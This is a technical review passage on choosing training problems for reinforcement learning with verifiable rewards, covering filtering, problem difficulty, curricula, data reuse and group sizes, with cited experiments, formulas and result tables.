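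A matching answer also does not prove that the question makes sense. The Skywork team found that its models had correctly answered "Which number is greater than 0.7", a multiple-choice question whose options were missing. The models may have seen the original question or guessed. The team therefore had two language models vote 16 times each on whether each problem was clear and complete, and removed problems with fewer than 9 favourable votes out of 32.

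To test whether all this work improves training, the same team trained an early 32-billion-parameter model on its own mathematics data and, separately, on the data behind DeepScaleR. With the DeepScaleR data, the AIME 2024 score rose slightly, then fell sharply after 300 steps and ended where it began. The team's own data came from more varied sources and was filtered more strictly, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of variety and filtering. But when the team added back hard problems with doubtful reference answers, early progress was only slightly slower and the difference over 900 steps was negligible. In this case, variety and difficulty probably mattered more than the strictest answer check.

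### Code, science and puzzles

A coding problem needs a set of tests instead of a stored answer, and good tests are scarce. The Skywork team kept only problems whose original solution passed every test, which left 13,700. The team's checker accepts only one output for each input, so a problem with several valid outputs is unusable unless someone writes a special checker for it.

The *Olmo 3* team enlarged the supply of problems by having models write the missing tests. For each problem, a model produced a cleaner wording, a solution and a set of tests. The team kept the problem if the solution passed more than 80% of the tests, and deleted the tests that the solution failed. This check would miss a misreading of the problem that the solution and the tests share.

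In the sciences, the answer is often a sentence, which is hard for a program to compare with a reference answer. In *BioAlchemy*, Hsu, Gökdemir and colleagues (2026) generated 345,000 biology questions from 77,700 research papers and made most of them multiple choice. Multiple-choice answers are trivial to check, but a model can guess them, a problem Albalak and colleagues had tried to eliminate. The alternative is to use a language model as the verifier. For university exam questions, the *Olmo 3* team had Qwen3-32B compare each response with a reference answer and score it between 0 and 1.

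Hsu and colleagues also found that the mix of topics in existing science datasets differs from that in current research. Computational biology accounts for 45% of recent biology papers in the PubMed database but less than 1% of the biology questions in TextbookReasoning, a dataset drawn from university textbooks. Botany accounts for 0.6% of the papers and 16% of the questions. A large science dataset may therefore give a model little practice in the work its users care about.

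A program can generate any number of puzzles along with their correct answers, so the answers don't need checking, but it is less clear whether puzzles teach a model anything useful. *Olmo 3* took half of its 30,186 mathematics problems from OMEGA, which generates problems from templates, and halved the share of eight task types on which the model did especially badly. It also tried a separate set of puzzles with reference answers but saw no benefit on its other tests.

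### Training on one problem

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, filled every batch with 128 copies of the same problem and sampled 8 rollouts for each copy. Their main model was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The best single problem did about as well as the set of 1,209 from which it came:

| Training problems | MATH-500 | Average of six mathematics benchmarks |
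|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0 | 17.6 |
| 1 | 73.6 | 35.7 |
| 2 | 74.8 | 36.6 |
| 1,209 | 73.6 | 35.9 |

Training on all 7,500 problems in the MATH training set gave an average score of 36.7, only slightly higher than training on a single problem. Almost every problem the researchers tried on its own raised the MATH-500 score by 30 points or more. The exceptions were problems so hard that the model rarely earned a reward.

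One of the successful problems asks for the wind speed that produces a certain pressure on a sail. The untrained model could already do nearly all of it and had difficulty only with the last step, finding the cube root of 2,048. The stored answer, 12.8, is slightly wrong, since the correct value is about 12.70. Scores rose in every area of MATH-500 after training on this problem, though it is hard to see how it could teach a model to solve geometry or number theory problems.

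Training more likely made the model use abilities it already had. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the gain to better answer formatting, both when training on some single problems and when training on the full set. When they trained with only an entropy bonus and no reward, the MATH-500 score still rose by 27.4 points, almost three quarters of the gain in the table. The Qwen models had also partly memorized MATH-500, which may have helped.

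In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu and colleagues checked the result on other tasks. Training on one example worked when the model was already good at that kind of task. On difficult logic puzzles, where both of their models were weak, it barely helped. So one problem can be enough to bring out a skill the model already has, but there is no sign that it can teach a new one.

The comparison is also limited in scale, because Wang and colleagues cut off responses at 3,072 tokens and never compared one problem with tens of thousands. At the larger end, the *Olmo 3* team trained a 32-billion-parameter model for 2,300 steps on a mixture of problems. The version of that mixture used for the smaller model contained about 105,000 prompts. The team stopped training because it ran out of compute, before performance had fully levelled off.

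Training on a single problem can also keep improving a model long after it has learned to solve that problem. With the sail problem, training accuracy was close to 100% before step 100, but the average test score rose by another 3.4 points by step 1,540. Overfitting appeared only after about 1,400 steps, or 1.4 million rollouts. By then, the model's answers to the training problem surrounded the correct calculation with unreadable text in several languages, though its answers to test problems remained readable and accurate.

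### Choosing a small subset

A less extreme approach is to keep the most useful fraction of a dataset. *LIMR* (2025) introduced a score for this purpose and used it to select 1,389 problems out of 8,523. Training on the selection matched or exceeded training on the full set. The score compares a problem's reward over time with the average of all problems. *SPaCe* (2025), which describes a competing method, gives the formula as

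$$s_i=1-\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K}(r_i^k-\bar r^k)^2}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}(1-\bar r^k)^2},$$

where $r_i^k$ is the reward on problem $i$ in pass $k$ through the data, $\bar r^k$ is the average over all problems in that pass, and $K$ is the number of passes.

Suppose the average reward rises from 0.3 to 0.5 to 0.7 over three passes. A problem whose reward goes from 0.2 to 0.5 to 0.8 scores 0.98, because it closely follows the model's average improvement. A problem the model always solves scores 0, as does one it never solves in this example. The method therefore favours problems the model is getting better at and discards those that give no signal.

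Computing the score requires first training on the full dataset. Wang and colleagues' method has the same drawback, because they ranked problems by how much the accuracy on each varied during a preliminary run of 500 steps. Selecting problems this way saves compute only if the subset is reused for several later runs or for other models, though a problem that suits one model may be too easy for another.

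The gains can also be too small to measure. For a 0.5-billion-parameter model, *SPaCe* reports MATH-500 scores of 20.0% before training, 20.3% with the LIMR method and 20.7% with its own. The standard error at these scores is about 1.8 points for 500 problems, so the three results are indistinguishable. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) summarises the original experiments more favourably, as showing that selected subsets help smaller models.

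Newer methods avoid the preliminary training run. *DE-Venus* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) samples several answers to each candidate problem from the existing model and selects problems by pass rate and uncertainty. Training on the selected 58% of problems gave better results on public benchmarks than training on all of them. How much data can be removed varies with the task. In safety training, 13% to 31% of the relevant data was enough to preserve the main safety scores. In training for empathy in medical conversations, removing 28% of the examples lowered scores by up to 1.9 points.

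### Reusing the same problems

In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested how often a model can train on the same problems. They held the total amount of training constant and varied the number of distinct problems, so runs with fewer problems repeated each one more often. Every set of problems had the same spread of difficulty. Repeating problems up to 25 times did not noticeably lower the score on held-out problems, but 100 repetitions produced clear signs of overfitting.

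This fits one of Wang and colleagues' results. Their run on 1,209 problems stopped improving after about 1,000 steps of 128 problems each, or 106 passes through the data. Their run on a single problem, which the model saw 128 times in every step, seems to conflict with it, but the two studies measure different things. Tan and colleagues tested on new problems of the same kind as the training data, where a model can learn more from a richer set. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, training on one problem led to almost the same score as training on 1,209, which suggests that both runs drew out about as much ability as this model could show in its short responses.

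For planning, the useful quantity is the number of times a run presents a problem, $B_pM$ (problems per batch times updates). To stay within 25 repetitions, a run needs at least

$$N_{\text{distinct}}=\frac{B_p\,M}{25}$$

distinct problems. The training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero involved about 333,000 presentations, so by this rule it would have needed about 13,300 problems. The figure of 25 comes from mathematics and Qwen2.5 models, and the point between 25 and 100 at which repetition starts to hurt is unknown. Even so, the rule suggests that a team with 15,000 good problems has enough for a long run and would gain more from improving them than from collecting more.

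### Mixing domains

More mathematics problems may be unnecessary, but problems from other fields may still be needed. Tan and colleagues trained models only on the mathematics part of Guru, a 2025 collection of 92,000 problems from several domains. Scores rose on mathematics tests from grade school level to AIME but barely changed on coding and science questions, and some of the larger models got worse at logic puzzles. Tan and colleagues cite the Guru study among work in which training in one domain sometimes helped and sometimes hindered performance in another.

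He and colleagues also trained only on mathematics, with more encouraging results. Qwen2.5-7B's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rose from 25.3% to 41.7%. Physics improved most, from 27.8% to 53.0%, and chemistry least, from 21.4% to 28.2%.

Part of this gain probably has little to do with science. GPQA questions have four options, so blind guessing gives 25%. One of the smaller models that He and colleagues started from scored 19.1% overall and 4.4% in chemistry, far below chance, so it often failed to give a usable answer. Any training that fixes this will raise the score. Response length may also have contributed, since He and colleagues allowed 10,000 tokens when they trained the 7-billion-parameter model, while Tan and colleagues allowed 4,096.

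The *Olmo 3* team trained on several domains at once. Before the final run, it trained on each dataset separately for 500 to 1,000 steps and watched how the test scores developed. It then combined the most promising sets in roughly equal amounts: 30,186 prompts each for mathematics and for following precise instructions, 23,110 for code and 21,387 for general chat. The 7-billion-parameter model changed as follows:

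| Test | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 75.9 | 88.2 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 28.3 | 41.6 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 60.6 | 66.5 |
| OMEGA (generated mathematics) | 40.5 | 45.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 62.7 | 64.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 74.6 | 71.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 75.1 | 75.2 |

The largest gains were in following instructions, such as a limit on the number of words, partly because the training prompts used some of the same types of constraint as the IFEval benchmark. Programming did not improve, even though it made up more than a fifth of the data. Training on a domain therefore does not guarantee improvement, especially if earlier training has already made the model good at it.

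These results do not show how much each domain contributed, because the team lacked the resources for full runs with one domain left out. Its short trials may also have favoured data that a model learns from quickly over data that improves it most in the end. It is safest to include every domain where the model must improve and to keep testing the others for losses.

### What a dataset release should disclose

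When a model trained on a new dataset beats an older one, the data may be the reason, but so may the training settings. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data*, reviewed more than 150 studies and system reports and list what a release should contain to make such gains traceable. For RLVR, the main items are:

- the sources and their shares, and any models that wrote or rewrote problems or answers;
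- the filtering rules, and which test sets the developers checked for overlap and by what method;
- the verifier, with its version and its rule for extracting answers;
- for any claim about difficulty, the model, the number of rollouts, the temperature and the date of the estimate;
- the number of distinct problems, how often training repeated them, the compute used and the evaluation settings.

Differences in training settings make it hard to tell from DeepMath-103K's results which dataset is better. The model that He and colleagues trained from Qwen2.5-7B scored 20.4% on AIME 2024, against 15.6% for Open-Reasoner-Zero, which started from the same base model but used other data. Their model trained from R1-Distill-1.5B scored 37.3%, below DeepScaleR's 42.3%, though it was 1.2 points ahead on AIME 2025. He and colleagues tested all the models in the same way, but each team had trained its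 model with its own settings. Comparing the datasets fairly would require training the same base model on each, with identical settings and the same number of updates.

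## How hard should the problems be?

GRPO learns from a problem only when some rollouts succeed and others fail, so the useful problems are those the model solves some of the time. Researchers broadly agree on this, but some recommend problems of medium difficulty and others the hardest ones available. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how often the model in each experiment could solve the problems called "hard".

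### The chance of a mixed group

A problem with pass rate $p$ produces a zero-variance group with probability $p^n+(1-p)^n$. In every other case the group is mixed and gives a learning signal, so the chance of a mixed group is

$$S_n(p)=1-p^n-(1-p)^n.$$

| Pass rate $p$ | 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts | 64 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1% | 2% | 6% |
| 0.01 | 8% | 15% | 47% |
| 0.05 | 34% | 56% | 96% |
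| 0.10 | 57% | 81% | over 99% |
| 0.25 | 90% | 99% | over 99% |
| 0.50 | 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

The formula is symmetric, so a problem with a pass rate of 0.95 gives a mixed group as rarely as one with a pass rate of 0.05. For very hard problems, the chance of a mixed group is roughly $np$, so doubling the group size roughly doubles the chance. The chance reaches one half at a pass rate of about $0.69/n$, which is 8% for groups of 8 and 1% for groups of 64. So a problem that is too hard for a small group may be suitable for a large one.

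### Difficulty depends on the model

A problem's pass rate depends on the model attempting it, so no dataset can supply a difficulty label that is right for every model. *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) took 15,470 problems that OpenAI's small model GPT-5-nano did not always solve, and gave a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, eight attempts at each. Between the two models, 32.3% of the problems changed category (never solved, sometimes solved or always solved). The problems also appeared harder under a smaller token limit, because more rollouts ran out of tokens before reaching an answer.

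A problem's difficulty also changes during training. Li, Chen and Lu (2026), in *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, followed 1,495 GSM8K problems through a GRPO run on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, sampling 32 answers to each problem at 14 points. The average pass rate rose from 66% to 80%. Of the 270 problems that began with a pass rate between 37.5% and 62.5%, only 56 were still in that range at the end. Some of this movement is sampling error, since 32 answers leave a standard error of about 9 percentage points on a pass rate of 50%. The problems' order of difficulty changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.81 between the start and the end. Pass rates measured early in training therefore still rank problems by difficulty fairly well, but they don't reliably show which problems are of medium difficulty later.

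### How GRPO weights hard and easy problems

Choosing problems is not the only way to favour a level of difficulty, because GRPO's formula for the advantage does so too. If the advantage were simply the reward minus the group's mean, the average update for a problem would follow $\nabla_\theta p$, the direction that raises its pass rate fastest. GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which for rewards of 0 and 1 is about $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. In a large group, the average update becomes

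$$\frac{\nabla_\theta\,p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=2\,\nabla_\theta\arcsin\sqrt{p}.$$

The factor $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ is 2 at a pass rate $p$ of 0.5, 3.3 at 0.1 and 10 at 0.01. GRPO therefore gives extra weight to problems that are very hard or very easy for the model.

Small groups limit the effect. A mixed group of eight has at least one correct rollout, and with exactly one the factor is 3.0, only one and a half times that of an evenly split group. Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, measured the factor in training runs with groups of eight. Among mixed groups, it averaged 2.84 on their hard problems and 2.43 on their easy ones, a difference of 17%.

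Liu, Chen and colleagues regard the extra weight as a bias. Their variant, Dr. GRPO, leaves out the division, so the advantage is $r_i-\mu$. Lite PPO instead divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. This keeps the overall size of the updates steady without giving some problems extra weight, because every advantage in the batch has the same divisor.

The choice between the three seems to matter little. Khatri and colleagues found that all three performed about equally well, and chose the batch-wide version because it was marginally better and had a sound theoretical basis. Their groups had 16 rollouts, so GRPO's factor could vary only between 2.0 and 4.1. It can vary far more in groups of several hundred, so their result may not hold there.

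### Filtering before training

The simplest way to control difficulty is to have the starting model attempt every problem several times and keep those whose pass rate falls within a chosen range. The Skywork team removed only the problems that its model always or never solved. Others use narrower ranges, such as 0.2 to 0.8.

Sixteen attempts at each of 50,000 problems add up to 800,000 rollouts, about 15% of the 5.3 million used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Later runs from the same starting model can reuse the results.

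However, a model's pass rate over a few attempts is only a rough measure of a problem's difficulty. Chakma and colleagues tested how repeatable difficulty labels are, using Qwen2.5-0.5B and 1,023 problems from the MATH dataset. They called a problem difficult if the model solved it in at most 10% of attempts. With 8 attempts per problem, two measurements of the same model should agree on only 63% of the problems labeled difficult in at least one of them. With 16 attempts, the figure rises to 73%, and reaching 80% takes about 40. Reaching 90% would take an estimated 242 attempts, because so many problems have pass rates close to the threshold.

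An experiment by Chakma and colleagues gives limited evidence on whether this noise harms training. They trained models after removing one of two sets of problems, which held 5% and 28% of the usable learning signal. The resulting models differed by less than one point on held-out problems, but the experiment was too small to detect a difference of that size reliably. Rough labels are probably good enough for removing problems that rarely give a mixed group, but they are not good enough to establish that a particular problem is beyond the model.

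### Filtering during training

Because difficulty changes during training, one can instead filter problems using the rollouts that training already produces. These methods handle zero-variance groups differently, so they use different amounts of compute.

When all the rollouts in a group get the same reward, the option that takes the least compute is to drop the group from the batch, since this needs no extra rollouts. Such a group doesn't change the direction of the update, but including it in the average makes the update smaller. The disadvantage of dropping groups is that the number left varies from step to step and shrinks as the model improves.

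DAPO's dynamic sampling keeps the number constant by refilling the batch. On average, one mixed group then costs

$$\frac{n}{S_n(p)}$$

rollouts. With groups of 8, that is 9 rollouts at a pass rate of 0.25 but 24 at a pass rate of 0.05. For a whole dataset, the cost depends on the share of groups that are mixed. If only 40% are, refilling the batch takes two and a half times as many rollouts.

*Olmo 3* uses active sampling, which also fills the batch with mixed groups but runs sampling and training at the same time. The sampling GPUs keep producing groups, and the program discards the zero-variance ones until the trainer has enough mixed ones. This needs about as many rollouts as DAPO's method, but the GPUs spend less time waiting for each other.

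Refilling can also enforce a narrower band. Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, compared several bands with plain GRPO and with filtering before training. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with 16 rollouts per problem and always filled the batch to 16 problems. The table gives the average score on five mathematics benchmarks, in percent:

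| Method | Pass rates kept | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 20.2 |
| Plain GRPO | all | 26.3 |
| Filtered beforehand by the starting model | 0.2 to 0.8 | 26.3 |
| Filtered beforehand by a larger model | 0.2 to 0.8 | 28.4 |
| Filtered during training | above 0 and below 1 | 27.3 |
| Filtered during training | 0.2 to 0.8 | 29.8 |
| Filtered during training | 0.3 to 0.7 | 30.1 |
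| Filtered during training | 0.4 to 0.6 | 29.9 |

Filtering problems during training worked better than filtering them beforehand to the same range of pass rates, probably because the selected problems got harder as the model improved. When Bae and colleagues tested the starting model on the selected problems, it solved fewer and fewer in later batches, while the model in training continued to solve about half. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 41.8% when problems were filtered to pass rates between 0.3 and 0.7, against 39.6% with plain GRPO.

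Small differences in the table mean little. Each score comes from one training run, and one of the five benchmarks is an AIME exam, where a score can only change by whole problems. Other results also show signs of noise. Removing only the never-solved problems gave 24.9% and removing only the always-solved ones gave 24.2%, both below plain GRPO, yet removing both kinds gave 27.3%. The gain from the band of 0.3 to 0.7 is more convincing because it includes a 7.4-point improvement on MATH-500, which has 500 problems.

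Narrow bands require more rollouts to fill each batch because they reject many suitable problems by chance. If the model solves a problem exactly half the time, a group of 16 rollouts will contain between 5 and 11 correct ones in 92% of cases, so the problem usually passes a filter of 0.3 to 0.7. But a filter of 0.4 to 0.6 accepts only 7, 8 or 9 correct rollouts, so it rejects this ideal problem 45% of the time. In Bae and colleagues' runs with the narrowest band, the model overtook plain GRPO's best validation score in less than half as many updates, but each batch took so many rollouts to fill that the whole run lasted longer.

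### Retiring solved problems

A fourth method saves rollouts by permanently removing problems that have become easy. Khatri and colleagues tracked each problem's pass rate and removed the problem once the rate reached 0.9. The idea, which comes from the developers of the Polaris dataset, is that problems that become easy usually stay easy.

Both retiring problems and dropping zero-variance groups raised the performance ceiling when each was tested separately. The longer leave-one-out runs showed no clear effect on the ceiling, so difficulty filtering probably mainly affects training speed. Bae and colleagues report higher final scores, but they did not fit curves, and their runs cannot show whether plain GRPO would have caught up given more compute.

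If a problem is removed permanently, the model may later forget how to solve it. In the GSM8K run that Li and colleagues followed, the pass rate on more than half of the problems rose and then fell, or fell and then rose, at least once, by at least 12.5 points each way. Some of these reversals are sampling error. A team can guard against forgetting by occasionally testing a sample of the removed problems and returning those the model no longer solves.

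### Easy problems alongside hard ones

Forgetting becomes serious when the training set contains only hard problems. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on three sets of 5,000 problems in the *IsoCompute* experiments. The model had failed all 128 attempts at each hard problem. It solved the easy problems 30% to 60% of the time and the very easy ones 60% to 90%.

| Training set | Effect |
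|---|---|
| Hard only | Large losses on easy and very easy problems |
| Half hard, half easy | Most of those losses avoided, slightly lower score on hard problems |
| Half hard, a quarter easy, a quarter very easy | No further benefit, sometimes worse on both hard and easy problems |

Their "easy" problems are close in difficulty to the middle band in other studies. The model's sampled answers to these problems are nearly always a mix of correct and incorrect, so the problems provide regular updates that keep existing skills in use. Very easy problems produce such a mix less often, and they take the place of problems the model could learn more from.

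Bauer, Walshe and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Less*, asked a similar question about very small datasets. They generated counting, graph and spatial puzzles and trained Qwen3-4B on 100, 200 or 500 of them. One version of each set was all easy, and the other contained roughly equal numbers of easy, medium and hard puzzles. Accuracy in percent on new puzzles of all three levels was:

| Training set | Untrained model | 100 puzzles | 200 puzzles | 500 puzzles |
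|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, easy | 31.3 | 21.9 | 40.0 | 44.2 |
| Counting, mixed | 31.3 | 44.2 | 43.4 | 35.5 |
| Graphs, easy | 29.4 | 33.3 | 32.9 | 36.5 |
| Graphs, mixed | 29.4 | 29.1 | 32.7 | 34.0 |
| Spatial, easy | 26.1 | 49.9 | 56.7 | 53.1 |
| Spatial, mixed | 26.1 | 56.6 | 54.3 | 55.7 |

The headline result, that mixed sets can be five times as efficient as easy ones, comes from a single pair of runs in which 100 mixed counting puzzles did as well as 500 easy ones. Training on 500 mixed puzzles gave worse results than training on 100. The mixed set of 100 also looks especially good because the run on 100 easy puzzles became unstable and ended below the untrained model. The study did not repeat any run with a different seed. Its text also gives higher accuracies for the mixed counting runs than its table does, such as 50.0% where the table has 44.2%.

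On graphs, training on the easy sets worked better because the larger graphs in the mixed sets needed longer answers. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the program found no usable answer in about 70% of the mixed-set rollouts. Bauer and colleagues had also labeled the puzzles by how many of ten other models could solve them, so the labels did not measure difficulty for Qwen3-4B under this token limit. A mixed set is a reasonable choice when only a few hundred problems are available, if the model has enough tokens to finish the hard ones.

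### Moving from easier to harder problems

A curriculum changes the mix of problems during training, usually from easy to hard. The simplest kind sorts the problems once, before training starts. Li and colleagues did this on GSM8K and reached 65.2% accuracy, compared with 64.4% for plain GRPO, even though the difficulty labels became outdated. Late in one run, the next 500 problems had an average pass rate of 40% according to the original labels, but the model by then solved them 56% of the time.

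Li and colleagues also tested a curriculum that followed the model. It trained only on problems whose current pass rate lay in a certain band and moved to a harder band when progress stopped. The results, averaged over three seeds, were:

| Training | GSM8K accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 64.4 |
| Always pass rates of 0.375 to 0.625 | 64.5 |
| Problems sorted once, easy to hard | 65.2 |
| Curriculum, after the band of 0.25 to 0.5 | 65.9 |
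| Curriculum, 100 updates into the band of 0.125 to 0.375 | 64.1 |

The curriculum worked best when it stopped at moderately hard problems, and going further lost the gain. This held for all three seeds. The comparison also somewhat favors the other methods, because their scores are the best they reached on the test set at any time. Still, the scores differ by less than two points, on one small model and one easy dataset. The fixed middle band brought no improvement here, whereas Bae and colleagues found a clear one on competition problems. Plain GRPO already got mixed groups from many GSM8K problems, so the filter may have had less waste to remove.

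*DRIVE* (Zhu, Cai and colleagues, 2025), from Tencent's Hunyuan team, uses the most aggressive curriculum. The team trained a 32-billion-parameter model for competitive programming, first by teaching it to imitate solutions from DeepSeek-R1 and then by reinforcement learning. The first stage of reinforcement learning used about 9,000 problems of varied difficulty, with 8 rollouts per problem, and was meant to make the model's answers more varied and less repetitive. The second stage started from 175 problems in a version of the LiveCodeBench benchmark and used only the 72 hardest, then the 50 hardest, and finally the 25 hardest, with at least 64 rollouts per problem.

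| Training | LiveCodeBench 08-11 | LeetCode contests | Codeforces contests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 60.2 | 57.8 | 11.5 |
| Only the 9,000 varied problems | 67.6 | 59.2 | 10.2 |
| Only the hard problems | 63.6 | 55.0 | 14.2 |
| Both stages | 69.9 | 65.3 | 18.2 |
| Both stages, with 109 more hard problems | 71.2 | 67.8 | 18.8 |

The combination did better than either stage alone. Training on hard problems alone lowered the LeetCode score, much as hard-only training caused forgetting in the *IsoCompute* experiments. A larger internal model showed a similar pattern. Its scores on both sets of contests dropped after the first stage, then rose well above the starting point after the second.

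It is less clear that difficulty was the cause. The second stage also used at least eight times as many rollouts per problem and a longer token limit. On a problem with a pass rate of 0.05, going from 8 to 64 rollouts raises the chance that a group has both correct and incorrect answers from 34% to 96%. Zhu and colleagues blame easy problems for the failure of another run, which used all 175 benchmark problems and halved the LeetCode score. But that run also used the smaller groups and skipped the first stage. The contest sets have only 32 and 33 problems, so the eight-point gain on Codeforces over training on the varied problems amounts to fewer than three problems.

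### The hardest problems or a middle band?

The strongest claim for hard problems comes from Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*. They supposed that a team could afford to train on only a tenth of a dataset and compared four ways of choosing it. All runs had the same number of problems, rollouts and updates. The table shows how many points each model gained on GSM8K:

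| Model | Easiest tenth | Tenth nearest the median | Hardest tenth | Random tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 26.7 | 34.2 | 29.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 24.3 | 39.4 | 34.9 |
| Phi-4 | 14.9 | 28.5 | 37.3 | 36.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.5 | 39.4 | 40.3 | 39.4 |

Training on the hardest problems gave the best results every time. To explain this, Pikus and colleagues counted the training steps in which the rollouts earned different rewards. For Qwen3-4B, rewards differed in 34% of steps on the hardest tenth of problems and 4% on the easiest tenth. The rollouts for easy problems soon all earn the same reward and so give no signal, while hard problems continue to give one.

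However, the advantage over a random choice was only 1 to 5 points, much less than over the easiest problems. Part of the gain may have come from learning to give answers in the expected form. Qwen3-14B gained 39 points, so it started at 61% or lower, whereas the older 8-billion-parameter *Tulu 3* model was at 84% before its reinforcement learning. A model that often gives its answer in the wrong form will fail many simple problems, which will then end up in the "hardest" tenth. Hard problems also helped on a test of 15 AIME questions, but only raised the number solved from 5 to 6.

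*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) recommends the opposite. It grouped problems by the results of eight attempts at each and trained Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Medium problems helped most, easy ones brought smaller but stable gains, and hard ones helped least. Training on easy and medium problems together worked better than training on the full dataset.

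The two studies define "hard" differently. In the first, hard problems are the hardest tenth of GSM8K, a grade-school dataset, and a third of the training steps on them still gave a signal. In the second, hard problems are those the model failed all eight times, so many of the first study's hard problems would count as medium there. The median GSM8K problem is easy for a modern model, so the "medium" set of Pikus and colleagues offered little to learn.

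Another disadvantage of rarely solved problems is that their few correct answers may be right for the wrong reasons. The second study also trained the smaller model on one problem at a time, using ten problems from each level. Some of the hard problems improved its test scores, but many lowered them, sometimes below the untrained model's. On one geometry problem, the model earned the reward by writing "40" with no reasoning. When such an answer is the only correct one in its group, GRPO strongly reinforces guessing.

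Bae and colleagues offer a theoretical argument for the middle. Given a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, there is a formula for the best possible policy, and they take its distance from the starting policy as a measure of how much a problem can teach. They claim that this distance is at least

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{2\beta^2},$$

which is largest at a pass rate of 0.5. But the expression is only an approximation for a strong penalty, and the distance can be smaller. At $p=0.9$ and $\beta=1$, the distance is 0.035 and the formula gives 0.045. With the weak penalties common in RLVR, the distance is close to $(1-p)/\beta$ for any problem the model solves from time to time, so it is greater for harder problems. By this measure, hard problems have the most left to teach, while medium ones give a signal more often.

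A sensible target is a current pass rate somewhere between 0.1 and 0.7, with the harder problems in that range becoming more useful as training goes on. The lower limit depends on the group size. With 8 rollouts, problems with a pass rate below 0.1 produce a group with both correct and incorrect answers about half the time or less. With 64 rollouts, the pass rate has to be below about 0.01 for this to happen. A team that doesn't want to choose a range can filter out only the zero-variance groups, which discards the least data and needs no threshold.

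### Problems the model never solves

It helps to check first whether the model really cannot solve the problems it keeps failing. Zero successes in 128 attempts is still compatible with a pass rate of about 2%. Chakma and colleagues retested 218 problems that had been set aside because they earned no reward during training, and the model solved 116 of them at least once in 128 attempts. Other problems look impossible because the token limit is too low or the reference answer is wrong.

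A team can leave out a problem that is currently too hard and test it again later, since pass rates rise as the model learns from other problems. The team can also sample more rollouts, but this takes a lot of compute. At a pass rate of 0.001, even a group of 64 rollouts has only a 6% chance of containing both correct and incorrect answers.

Making the problem easier can take less compute. Chakma and colleagues list several recent methods for doing this, such as giving the model the beginning of a correct solution or showing it extra information during training. If such help raises the pass rate from 0.001 to 0.1, the chance that a group of eight rollouts contains both correct and incorrect answers rises from 1% to 57%. But the model must eventually solve the problem without help, so the help has to shrink over time or the skill has to carry over to unaided attempts. *Mechanistically Interpreting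 the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* describes a different approach, in which hard problems were rewritten so that the model had to reason backwards, which made correct rollouts more likely.

A model may learn slowly from a problem even if it sometimes solves it. Earlier researchers had labelled some problems "unlearnable" because the model occasionally solved them but hardly improved. Chakma and colleagues found that it did improve on these problems, about a third as fast as on a comparison set that the earlier study had called learnable. The slow problems produced fewer mixed groups (sets of rollouts containing both successes and failures), with 2.1 per problem in each run against 3.1 for the comparison set. That explains only part of the difference, because more than a fifth of the slow problems produced at least as many mixed groups as the average learnable one. The rest is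 unexplained, so a team that sees no progress on a problem after many mixed groups has good reason to use its rollouts on other problems.

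## How many answers should be sampled per problem?

Researchers have used groups of 2 to 512 rollouts per problem, and experiments support both extremes. Most of these results are consistent once we account for each study's total rollout budget. Small groups with many updates work best when the budget is small, but with a large budget they eventually stop improving and larger groups overtake them.

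### What a larger group buys

A larger group of rollouts gives a steadier baseline. At a pass rate of $p$, the mean reward of $n$ rollouts has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For a problem the model solves half the time, this is 0.18 with 8 rollouts and 0.06 with 64. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) compared groups of 2, 4 and 8 on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and the training objective fluctuated most with groups of 2. A stronger KL penalty can dampen these fluctuations without extra rollouts.

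The group mean also has a small systematic effect, because it includes the reward of the rollout it is compared with. If $\mu_{-i}$ is the mean reward of the other $n-1$ rollouts, then

$$r_i-\mu=\frac{n-1}{n}\,(r_i-\mu_{-i}).$$

Before any division by the standard deviation, the advantage is therefore only $(n-1)/n$ of what it should be. This reduces it by 50% for pairs, 12.5% for groups of 8 and 1.6% for groups of 64. The reduction does no harm because it is the same for every rollout, so it acts like a lower learning rate.

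Small groups do more to weaken the signal from hard problems. Leaving aside clipping and differences in length, GRPO's update for one problem is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}A_i\,g_i=\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)}\;(\bar g_+-\bar g_-),$$

where $g_i$ is the direction that makes rollout $i$ more likely, $\bar g_+$ and $\bar g_-$ are the averages of these directions over correct and wrong rollouts, and $\hat p$ is the share of correct rollouts. In a small group, $\hat p$ is often 0 or 1, and the whole update vanishes. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calculates what fraction of the full-size update a group delivers on average:

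$$\varphi\approx 1-\frac{1}{8\,n\,p(1-p)}.$$

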